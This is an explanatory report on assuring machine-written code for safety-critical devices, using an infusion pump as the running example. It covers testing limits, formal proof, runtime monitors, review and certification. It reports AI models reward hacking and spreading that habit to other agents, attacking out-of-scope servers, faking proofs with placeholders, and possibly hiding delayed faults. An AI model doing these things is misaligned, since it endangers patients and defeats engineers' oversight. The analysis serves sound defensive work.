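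Cheating learned in training can also spread to models that never had that training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) from Meta and Duke University trained four open models on coding tasks with a test system that could be fooled. All four learned to fool it, and instructions forbidding this delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The researchers then gave other agents solutions from one of these models as reference material for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5 percent of its submissions after seeing three such examples and in 84.9 percent after ten. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 15 to 17 percent, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent.

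Here a lasting change in one model causes a temporary change in another. If a pump maker uses agents from several suppliers in one codebase, the agent it relies on could pick up a habit from another agent, even though the maker's own tests had not found that habit in it. Hu and colleagues measured only cheating, so their study doesn't show that wider misalignment spreads this way.

### From a misaligned model to harmful code

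These findings are used in an argument that a misaligned model could write harmful code for a safety-critical system. The argument has six premises, and some have stronger evidence than others.

| Premise | Best evidence | Laboratory evidence only? |
|---|---|---|
| Training sometimes rewards cheating | Reports from several developers about their own training | No |
| Rewarded cheating can spread to wider misconduct | Anthropic's study, supported by Betley and colleagues | Yes |
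| The misconduct can survive safety training and release tests | Anthropic's model after chat-based safety training | Yes |
| A model in this state would write harmful code into an ordinary product | Experiments on research code | Yes |
| The manufacturer's checks can miss the code | Knight Capital and Moonwell, where checks missed ordinary mistakes | Yes, for code meant to escape notice |
| No independent safeguard stops the resulting hazard | The Therac-25 | No |

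The third premise has some indirect support from outside the laboratory. Khursheed and colleagues point to two incidents in 2026 in which models broke rules. OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after reasoning that they were simulated. The researchers suggest that rewards for rule-breaking in training could be one factor. But both incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, and neither shows that the model was misaligned in ordinary programming work.

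The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Hiding a fault in pump software takes consistency over many files, and a model that gives sinister answers to a fifth of a set of odd questions doesn't necessarily have a stable purpose. It might just as well write software that fails visibly or works properly. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a released model, wrote less secure code for some customers in response to ordinary requests, but nobody has established the cause. One could answer that models are becoming more consistent and that even a slight tendency would matter because a single model serves thousands of manufacturers. This is a reason to test the premise, but it doesn't make the premise any better supported.

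A similar conclusion follows without the disputed steps. A model that has only learned to game its tests could still write a faulty dose limit, and if the pump has no independent cut-off, a patient gets an overdose. This can happen without wider misconduct or any intention to harm.

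## What testing and formal proof can establish

Before an infusion pump goes into service, the manufacturer can test it over a long period, prove mathematically that its code never commands a dose above the limit, or add a second device to monitor it. Each method has limitations that remain even if a better model writes the code.

### How many hours without a failure

Suppose the manufacturer runs the finished pump for T hours and sees no failure. If the pump fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of λ that makes a clean run only 5 percent likely:

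e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

A clean test of 3,000 hours therefore supports a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours. To show less than one failure per 10⁹ hours, the manufacturer would need

3 × 10⁹ hours ≈ 342,000 years.

The figure of 10⁹ comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners. The requirement formally excludes software faults. It is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

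Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in 10⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. A test that could reliably tell this system from one ten times worse would take 342 years.

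They also extrapolated from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause errors most often first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

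A pump may not need an airliner's failure rate. A thousand pumps on a test bench for a year would accumulate 8.8 million hours, which gives an upper bound of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. But if hospitals ran 100,000 pumps continuously, that bound would still allow 300 failures a year.

Confidence can also come from other evidence, such as the maker's record with similar pumps. Littlewood and Strigini show how much work this evidence has to do. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

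t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Anyone who claims after such a test that it will run for a million hours is relying almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) asks what regulators should conclude from the fact that expensive analyses supporting such claims are so often wrong.

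### Tests that don't resemble use

The 3/T bound assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the program stays the same, that somebody recognises every failure, and that the test situations are a fair sample of those in real use. Coding agents make several of these assumptions less likely to hold.

Each edit produces a new program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that apparently the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. If an agent changes the pump's code every day, no version accumulates many hours of operation.

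A pump that quadruples its dose limit after 1,000 hours of service violates the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Testing ten such pumps for 900 hours each would give 9,000 hours without failure and an upper bound of one failure per 3,000 hours, but no pump would reach the 1,000 hours at which its dose limit changes. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure rate can vary with running time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

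Passing every test puts a bound on the failure rate in use only if the tests are a fair sample of that use. An agent that reads the tests can break this assumption by writing code that does better on them than anywhere else. The compiler that memorised SpecBench's visible tests failed hidden ones, and running the visible tests for longer would not have revealed those failures.

The manufacturer can make the assumption hold again by freezing the code and then drawing new test situations from records of how nurses use pumps. If the pump fails a test and the agent fixes the code, the manufacturer has to draw a new sample.

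### Proving a small function correct

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies its specification. Suppose a function in the pump receives d, the units delivered in the last 60 minutes, and r, the units requested, and returns the dose x:

if r ≤ 10 − d, then x = r; otherwise x = 10 − d.

The specification has two parts. The precondition is what the rest of the program must guarantee before it calls the function:

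0 ≤ d ≤ 10 and r ≥ 0.

The postcondition is what the function must guarantee in return:

0 ≤ x ≤ r and d + x ≤ 10.

The verifier first finds the two paths through the function. On the first path, r is at most 10 − d and x equals r, so x is at least zero and no more than r, and d + x is at most 10. On the second path, r is greater than 10 − d and x equals 10 − d, so d + x is exactly 10 and x is less than r. The precondition limits d to at most 10, so x is also at least zero on this path. Both paths satisfy the postcondition, so the function is correct for every permitted input.

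Some verifiers do this reasoning with a program called a solver, which looks for values that satisfy the precondition but violate the postcondition. If the solver shows that none exist, the proof is complete. If an engineer deletes the requirement that d is at most 10, the solver can find a counterexample such as d = 12 and r = 1, for which the function returns a dose of −2.

Loops are harder to verify because they can run any number of times, so the verifier can't check every path one by one. Somebody has to supply an invariant, a claim that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. For this reason, *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, requires models to write the code, the specification and the proof material. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, which checks programs written in Rust, the proof material consists mostly of hints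 for a solver. In Lean, the author writes out the argument in more detail, and a small core program called the kernel checks it.

A proof can cover more inputs than any test suite could run. Two 32-bit inputs form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

### What must still be trusted

The checker guarantees that the stated postcondition follows from the code and the precondition, but not that d is the number of units delivered in the last hour. If another part of the program resets d at the start of each clock hour, the function's proof remains valid, but the pump can still exceed its limit. Catching this error requires a proof about the whole program, with d defined in terms of the delivery record.

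The engineer must also trust the verifier, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, and the processor. The proof may assume that numbers can grow without limit, but on the pump's chip a number that passes the maximum wraps round to a small one. The proof may also treat each function separately, which could miss a fault like the Therac-25's, which came from several tasks sharing a variable. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce errors in proofs. They considered it a more fundamental problem that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

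Another risk is that a coding agent can satisfy the verifier without proving anything. Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, though it gives a warning. Dafny has attributes, such as {:axiom} and {:verify false}, that make the verifier accept a claim without checking it (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026, citing the Dafny manual). An agent told to make verification succeed could use these constructs, just as an agent told to make tests pass might edit a test. Developers can block the simplest workarounds by searching for these constructs automatically and keeping the specification in a file that the agent can't change.

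### How well models write proofs

Models have become good at repairing proofs. DafnyBench tests whether they can restore enough of the missing proof hints in a Dafny program for the verifier to accept it. The best success rate rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). About 96 percent of the programs were solved by at least one model.

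Proving new programs is much harder, and a model can often write working code without being able to prove that it works. VeriContest is a benchmark of 946 programming contest problems with specifications for Verus. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports the benchmark's own results for GPT-5.5, which wrote correct code from a description 92.18 percent of the time but could prove existing correct code in only 13.95 percent of cases. Those results date from May, and new tools that combine Verus with Lean may do considerably better.

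One reason is that models usually write the program first and look for a proof afterwards. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *P3* with a function that finds the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and its proof follows the same steps. Another goes through the list, keeping track of the largest number so far. This version is shorter and perhaps more natural, but its proof needs an extra claim that is not in the specification, about every possible starting value. An agent that has already chosen the second version must discover that claim or start again.

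The P³ method makes the agent plan both the program and its proof before writing either. The plan specifies how the program divides the work, which claim connects the precondition to the postcondition, and which intermediate results the proof will need. The agent rejects plans whose parts don't fit together and, from the rest, picks the one that seems to need the least proof. It then writes the program and proof in Lean. It repairs small errors locally, but returns to planning if the proof needs an idea missing from the plan.

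Li and colleagues tested P³ with four models and compared it with two agents. One had the same tools but no strategy, and the other wrote the program first. The table gives the range of results across the models, using the better of these two agents for each model as the result for ordinary methods.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Better ordinary method | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, textbook-style functions | 189 | 60.8–72.0% | 72.0–77.2% |
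| AlgoVeri, classical algorithms | 77 | 33.8–40.3% | 39.0–48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0, parts of real software libraries | 108 | 11.1–17.6% | 15.7–22.2% |

Each agent attempted each task once, with a limit of three hours and $30. On the library tasks, a gain of 4.6 points is only five more solved tasks, so no single comparison there is convincing, but P³ did better in all twelve. Planning only the program helped less, and on the library tasks it did worse than writing the program first without a plan.

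The drop from the first row to the last matters more for a manufacturer. Library tasks require several functions to work together. For example, a lookup must return whatever an earlier call stored. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which success in Dafny fell by 92 percent when proofs had to hold across function boundaries. The pump's rolling-hour limit is a requirement of this kind, because the code that records doses and the code that limits them must agree.

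### FORGE and generated Java

Most manufacturers don't write their products' software in Dafny or Lean. Wei and colleagues built FORGE to check generated Java with established engineering tools. A model writes the Java, and FORGE extracts a state machine from it, which describes the program's operating modes and the events that move it between them. FORGE then uses the Java and the state machine to produce input for three verifiers, and returns any failure to the model for correction.

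The three verifiers check for different faults. Dafny checks each transition against its conditions. FDR4 explores the behavior of the whole machine and checks whether it can deadlock, which means reaching a point where nothing further can happen. Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks for modes that no operation covers. In one case, Isabelle found a final mode with no way out that Dafny and FDR4 had both accepted. A pump in such a mode might not respond to its stop button.

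FORGE ran five times on each of three controllers: a small ground robot, a chemical detector and a safety governor for an underwater vehicle. The controllers had 23 to 81 requirements and roughly 220 to 620 lines of Java. In all 15 runs, the code passed every verifier within two or three rounds. In 15 separate control runs, the model received compilation and extraction errors but not the verifiers' results, and the final code failed at least one verifier every time.

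None of the 30 single attempts without feedback passed, but this overstates how dangerous the first drafts were, because all ten attempts at the chemical detector failed to compile and all ten at the ground robot used a name that clashed with a reserved word. The control is stronger evidence that verification feedback revealed problems that compiling did not.

FORGE accepts only a restricted form of Java, and all the runs used Claude Opus 4.8 on controllers of a similar type. Nobody has yet proved that the extracted models mean the same as the Java, so Wei and colleagues describe the results as evidence for an assurance engineer to review. FORGE derives the Dafny conditions from the generated Java. If the language model wrote 40 where the requirement specified 10, the condition would probably contain 40 as well, and the proof would succeed. FORGE checks that each requirement has code declared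 to implement it, but not that the code does so correctly.

### When the statement is wrong

A proof shows that code meets a statement, but the statement may not express what people want, for example because it is too weak. The postcondition for the pump's dose function requires only that the dose stays within the request and the limit, so a function that always returns zero satisfies it, even though the patient would get no pain relief. A complete statement would require the dose to be the smaller of r and 10 − d.

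In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers translated the programs into Python and ran the contest's tests, only six passed. Forty-four were too slow and two used too much memory. The proofs did not cover speed, though the translation may have caused some of the slowness. In a pump or a protective relay, a correct answer that arrives too late can be a hazard.

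A statement can also be complete but wrong, as the 10-unit limit is for a small child. If one model writes both the code and the statement, the same misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a model that takes "any hour" to mean a clock hour may write a clock-hour rule, code that follows it, and a valid proof that the two agree.

Automated checks can detect some of these faults. Li and colleagues built the Lean4Commit0 specifications from real libraries and checked each in three ways. First, they ran the original library and required its results to satisfy the specification, which exposes statements that no correct program could meet. Second, they changed the library's behaviour and checked whether the specification rejected the new results. On average, the specifications rejected 98.6 percent of the changed versions. Third, they used a language model to look for trivial or irrelevant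 statements. VeriContest includes a similar set of altered cases, and FORGE has an audit for conditions that are simply "true", because its earlier templates had produced some.

For the dose function, the second check would replace the code with a version that always returns zero. That version satisfies the weak postcondition, so the engineer can see that the postcondition is missing something. But the method requires a trustworthy original to compare with, and a new pump doesn't have one.

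Asking a model whether a specification matches the request is less reliable. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team had a model judge whether tests matched the task they were meant to check. The best version of this judge had 76 percent precision and 87 percent recall against human labels, even though it was given the true solution.

The same paper observes that people often can't say everything they expect until a counterexample reveals an omission. Few clinicians can read a postcondition, but engineers could use a tool to turn it into a question about a specific case, such as whether the pump should allow 10 units at 9:59 and another 10 at 10:01. A nurse could answer that at once. Choosing the cases is difficult, because a tool based on the same misinterpretation as the model's code would select that one only by chance.

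### Monitors that force a safe state

A runtime monitor checks a system while it runs and intervenes when the system breaks a safety rule or is about to. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that monitors can keep a component's behaviour within safety limits even if nobody can verify how it works inside. The paper discusses language models running inside autonomous systems, and it presents a vision without experiments. The argument applies at least as well to generated code, which stays the same once engineers freeze it.

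For the pump, the monitor could be a separate circuit with its own flow sensor and a switch on the motor's power supply. It adds up the drug delivered in the last 60 minutes and cuts the power before the total reaches 10 units. If the motor can deliver at most v units per second, and detecting the problem and stopping the motor take s seconds, the monitor has to act when

units delivered ≥ 10 − v × s.

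With v = 2 and s = 0.5, it has to cut the power at 9 units. The patient then gets no more than 10 units an hour, whatever errors, shortcuts or hidden instructions the main program contains.

That guarantee requires the monitor to measure the dangerous quantity itself, because a program that controls the monitor's information also controls its decisions. The monitor must act in time, and the main program must not be able to switch it off or change its settings. Its rule must be right, and it must be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, and a monitor like this is a good candidate. One of FORGE's three controllers, the governor for the underwater vehicle, does a similar job by overriding the operator's commands to avoid a collision.

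A monitor also makes testing more useful. If the main program creates a hazard once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 1,000, the rate of harm is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

By the 3/T rule, testers could support the first figure (10⁻⁴ per hour) with 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, and the second (10⁻³ per intervention) with 3,000 successful interventions. Showing 10⁻⁷ per hour directly for the whole pump would take 30 million hours without a failure.

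Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the main program does. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some situations are harder to program for, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places. The same danger arises when one model writes both the dose limit and the monitor.

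A monitor also can't help much if there is no safe state to force the system into. Stopping is usually safe for a pump that delivers painkillers but may not be for one that delivers a drug to keep up the patient's blood pressure, and an aircraft can't switch off its flight controls in the air. In such cases the monitor has to hand control to a simpler program, which may do less but must work for as long as the emergency lasts. The manufacturer then has to establish that this program is correct and that switching to it doesn't cause an accident.

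Even where a safe state exists, unnecessary interventions have drawbacks. Nurses may learn to bypass a pump that keeps cutting out. A monitor that acts on a false reading can also create a hazard, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

### Which method catches which departure

The table compares the methods on the five kinds of departure. Its entries follow from how each method works and are not measured detection rates.

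| Departure | Tests the agent can see | Fresh tests from real use | Proof of a stated rule | Independent monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Many common ones | Those frequent enough to appear | Every violation of the rule | Limits the hazard it watches for |
| Wrong specification | No | Only if someone judges results against the intent | No | Only if its own rule is right |
| Test gaming | No | Usually | Yes, if the agent can't alter the rule | Limits the hazard it watches for |
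| Unrequested value choice | No | Only if someone questions the result | Only if someone has stated the choice | Rarely |
| Concealed contrary aim | No | Not if the trigger is rare | Only where it breaks the rule | Limits the hazard it watches for |

Proof has its clearest advantage over testing when code serves a concealed aim. A proof that the pump never exceeds 10 units in an hour covers every hour of service, so code that raises the limit after 1,000 hours can't pass. The verifier doesn't need to suspect anyone or know what the trigger is. But the proof would still succeed if hidden code sent patients' records to an outsider, because that wouldn't break the dose rule. An engineer can rule that out only by stating and proving another rule about what the pump may send.

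Value choices are the hardest for all these methods to check. A test can show that the pump keeps delivering the drug after its flow sensor fails, and a proof can establish that it always will, but neither can determine whether it should. A monitor that relies on the same sensor can't measure how much of the drug the patient is getting. Once the clinical team decides that the pump must stop and sound an alarm when the sensor fails, a verifier can check every path through the code against that rule.

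## Review by engineers and by other models

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it is merged, then approves it, comments on it or rejects it. Reviewers look for bugs, but they can also object that a specification is wrong, even if the code meets it and passes every test. For example, a reviewer can ask whether an infusion pump should keep running after its flow sensor fails, which is a question for people to answer.

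### What a reviewer needs

The stop routine saves a log entry before it cuts the motor. To catch this problem, a reviewer needs enough time to notice the order of the steps, and has to know that saving can hang and how the drug affects a patient's breathing. The reviewer also needs to find out whether there was a good reason to save the log entry first, and must not share the author's assumption that the memory always has room.

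Reviewers need time, competence, access to the reasons behind the code, and independence from its author, all of which are harder to ensure when the code is generated. Agents produce more code to review, and the people reviewing it write less code themselves. The reasons are recorded only in a transcript, if anyone kept it. The reviewer may be another copy of the model that wrote the code. The approval record looks the same whether or not all four conditions were met.

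### Twice as many changes per reviewer

The most detailed evidence on reviewers' time comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests (changes proposed for review). Developers who had averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 averaged 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many per reviewer.

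| Share of changes with | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, then 61 of every 100 changes at the start got no written comment from a person. By the end, there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 245 of those got no such comment.

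Meanwhile, the share of changes that were merged stayed nearly flat, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Neither figure shows that the lost review had little value. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it can't show whether they still catch faults, and reverts capture only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues also checked whether authors followed an AI-written change with a bug fix more often than with a new feature, and found no difference. They take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say the results don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. For example, none of these figures would include a pump that fails when its memory fills up after several months.

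The people who did review AI-written changes scrutinized them. These changes drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined a wider group of 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" apparently run many agents at once. Their review rate fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

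### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of the model. One copy wrote each piece of code. Two others reviewed it, seeing only the change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong and find out how.

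The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, which is an invented but brisk pace, reading them would take

1,009,272 / 500 ≈ 2,000 hours,

or about a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, but mostly he checked that the reviewing models were catching discrepancies. He was reviewing the review.

This was a favourable case because Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked on both versions, and the reviewers could compare every piece of new code with a working original. They had to decide whether the new code did the same as the old, a much narrower question than whether it did what users need.

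Even so, 19 known regressions got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line written as a debugging check also updated a list that the program needed. The new language leaves such checks out of the released version, so the update was lost. The translation looked right, and the debug version worked. The port also preserved an old off-by-one error, which a reviewer comparing the two versions would have counted as a match.

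People had found nineteen regressions by July, about two months after the merge. The reviewers' miss rate can't be calculated without the total number of faults. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. However, Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained an unreleased version of Bun, which supports Sumner's claim that the port is in everyday use. Serious breakage would therefore be hard to hide, but rare faults could go unnoticed.

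### Over-trust and loss of skill

Reviewers over-trust code when they rely on it more than its record justifies. In the New Relic survey reported by Help Net Security, technology leaders rated generated code above their own staff's, even though it had a higher rate of critical problems in operation. They praised its clean structure and consistent style. Reviewers notice style first, but they can learn almost nothing from it about how the code will behave when a sensor fails.

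Open-source projects show something similar. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person together with an AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the pattern for purely human work was the reverse. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that although changes from all five agents it studied merged faster than human ones, those from four of the agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused, in which case quick approval could be reasonable.

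These studies record what reviewers did, and over-trust is only one possible explanation. A direct test of over-trust would give engineers identical code with planted faults, tell half of them that a person wrote it, and compare what each group missed.

The evidence that reviewers are losing skill is thinner. He and colleagues cite a paper for the claim that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, but that paper appears from its title to be a conceptual framework. The mechanism is plausible, because people learn to spot faults partly by making and fixing them. Review also passes knowledge between colleagues, but not when a reviewer approves a change without comment. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

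If fewer people can judge the code, those who still can must do more of the work. According to the New Relic survey, operations engineers spend up to a third of their week repairing generated code. Futurism relays a report that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. Such a rule adds to the workload of the few engineers who can judge the code, and they may also be blamed for what they approve.

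### Programs that fail together

A second model can review every change at far lower cost than an engineer, but it adds little if it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from the 1986 experiment with human programmers mentioned earlier. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently, an assumption behind the hope that engineers could run several of them side by side and trust the majority. Students at two universities wrote the 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether radar reflections came from a missile, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it joined the main run of a million.

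The programs were very good. Six never failed, and every one of them succeeded on more than 99 percent of the tests. Yet on some tests eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on a full 1 percent of tests, independence would lead one to expect eight to coincide on only

C(27, 8) × 0.01⁸ × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0002

tests in the whole million. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the explanation that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

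Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They got 48 acceptable programs, written in three languages with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs, including some from different vendors' agents and some in each of the three languages, made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, even though a small one would contain them.

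Ron and colleagues still recommend combining programs, because having three of them vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for more than half of the 387 average, and any two better programs can outvote it. About 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed. The rest failed an average of about 416 tests each, calculated from the published averages, so voting hardly helped when two of the three programs shared a mistake.

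Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same on 224 contest problems with twelve models. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and only 24 percent when one model wrote all five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the permitted range, and these cases matter most in a pump.

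It isn't clear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. The stronger models in this study failed in more distinctive ways. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which did not test code, found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate models.

### What shared blind spots cost

Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share p of all faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

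p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each misses 10 percent and they are independent, both miss

0.1² = 0.01, or 1 percent.

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

If a first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 faults, a second reviewer whose errors are independent might find 90 of them, while one that tends to miss the same faults as the first might find only 45. A company that used the second kind of reviewer but assumed independence would expect 10 faults to remain when there were actually 55.

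The correlation between language models' errors can exceed 0.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. In the formula, a correlation of 0.77 would leave 7.9 percent of faults undetected, and the human range would leave 1.9 to 3.7 percent. These figures only illustrate how much the correlation matters, because forecasting errors are not the same as faults overlooked in code.

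Taking a majority vote among reviewers can discard a correct verdict. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions. Models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. When reviewing code for a pump, this is a reason to investigate any single reviewer's objection instead of letting the others outvote it, although doing so will produce more false alarms.

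### Whether models already review better than people

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents now supersede human inspection. The argument has some merit, since an engineer with twice the usual load may not read a change at all. Sumner gives an example of a fault that few tired engineers would catch. The new code passed a block of memory to another component to close, but freed it before that component had finished, so the program would have used the memory after freeing it and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing model found the fault by reading only the change.

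In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review plus one by a different company's model found 56.7 percent, the best result in the study. The second model may have helped because it was different or because it was better, since two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper outside model was no improvement on the original. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Song could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

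The rate depends heavily on the task. The agents that Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested recognised the flaw in about 70 percent of their own vulnerable programs, so an agent can write a flaw that it is able to recognise.

Model reviewers also flag correct code as faulty. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that the five models it tested frequently judged correct programs to violate their requirements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and a reviewer flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones. It correctly flags 16 changes and wrongly flags 98, so an engineer who checks them all wastes time on about six in seven. An agent that acts on the flags automatically may break working code. For this reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) evaluates a reviewer by whether the final program is correct, and counts the faults the reviewer introduces separately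 from those it fixes.

None of these studies tested people and models on the same faults. They support adding a model to the review but do not show whether it can replace the engineer. *The End of Code Review* concedes that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and that it may approve code without saying it is unsure, as a human usually would. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code. Its main remedy is to require agreement among several independent agents, but their errors may also be correlated.

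Checking whether code serves its purpose is a separate difficulty. In Song's experiment, the outside models did about as well when they saw only the code as when they also saw the original request. The planted errors may have been visible without the request, but the result gives no reason to expect these models to detect that a request was unwise. A model given only the pump's code, for example, lacks the information that the ward treats small children.

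He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review. A pump maker could have models read all the code, and have its engineers and a clinician review only the few hundred lines that can create a hazard and the reasons for them. It could also plant faults to measure how independent its reviewers are. If an engineer and a model each miss 20 of 200 planted faults, about two should escape both if their misses are independent. If 11 do, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and the maker should look for a different second reviewer.

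## Certification and liability rules for machine-written code

Certification is a regulator's or assessor's acceptance, based on documented evidence, that a system meets a safety standard. A company that makes medical pumps may be satisfied with its own tests, proofs and reviews, but it can't sell a pump until an outside assessor is satisfied too. If the pump later injures a patient, a court may examine the same evidence under quite different rules.

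### How DO-178C ranks aircraft software

Safety standards rank software by the harm its failure could cause and require more evidence at higher levels. The standard for aircraft is DO-178C, published in 2011. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software complies with the law. An applicant who uses it must satisfy every objective for the software's level and give the agency the supporting records on request.

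A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems sets the level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, with a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
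| C | Major, with reduced safety margins | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires someone other than the developer to check far more of them. At Level D, the source code isn't part of the approved design data.

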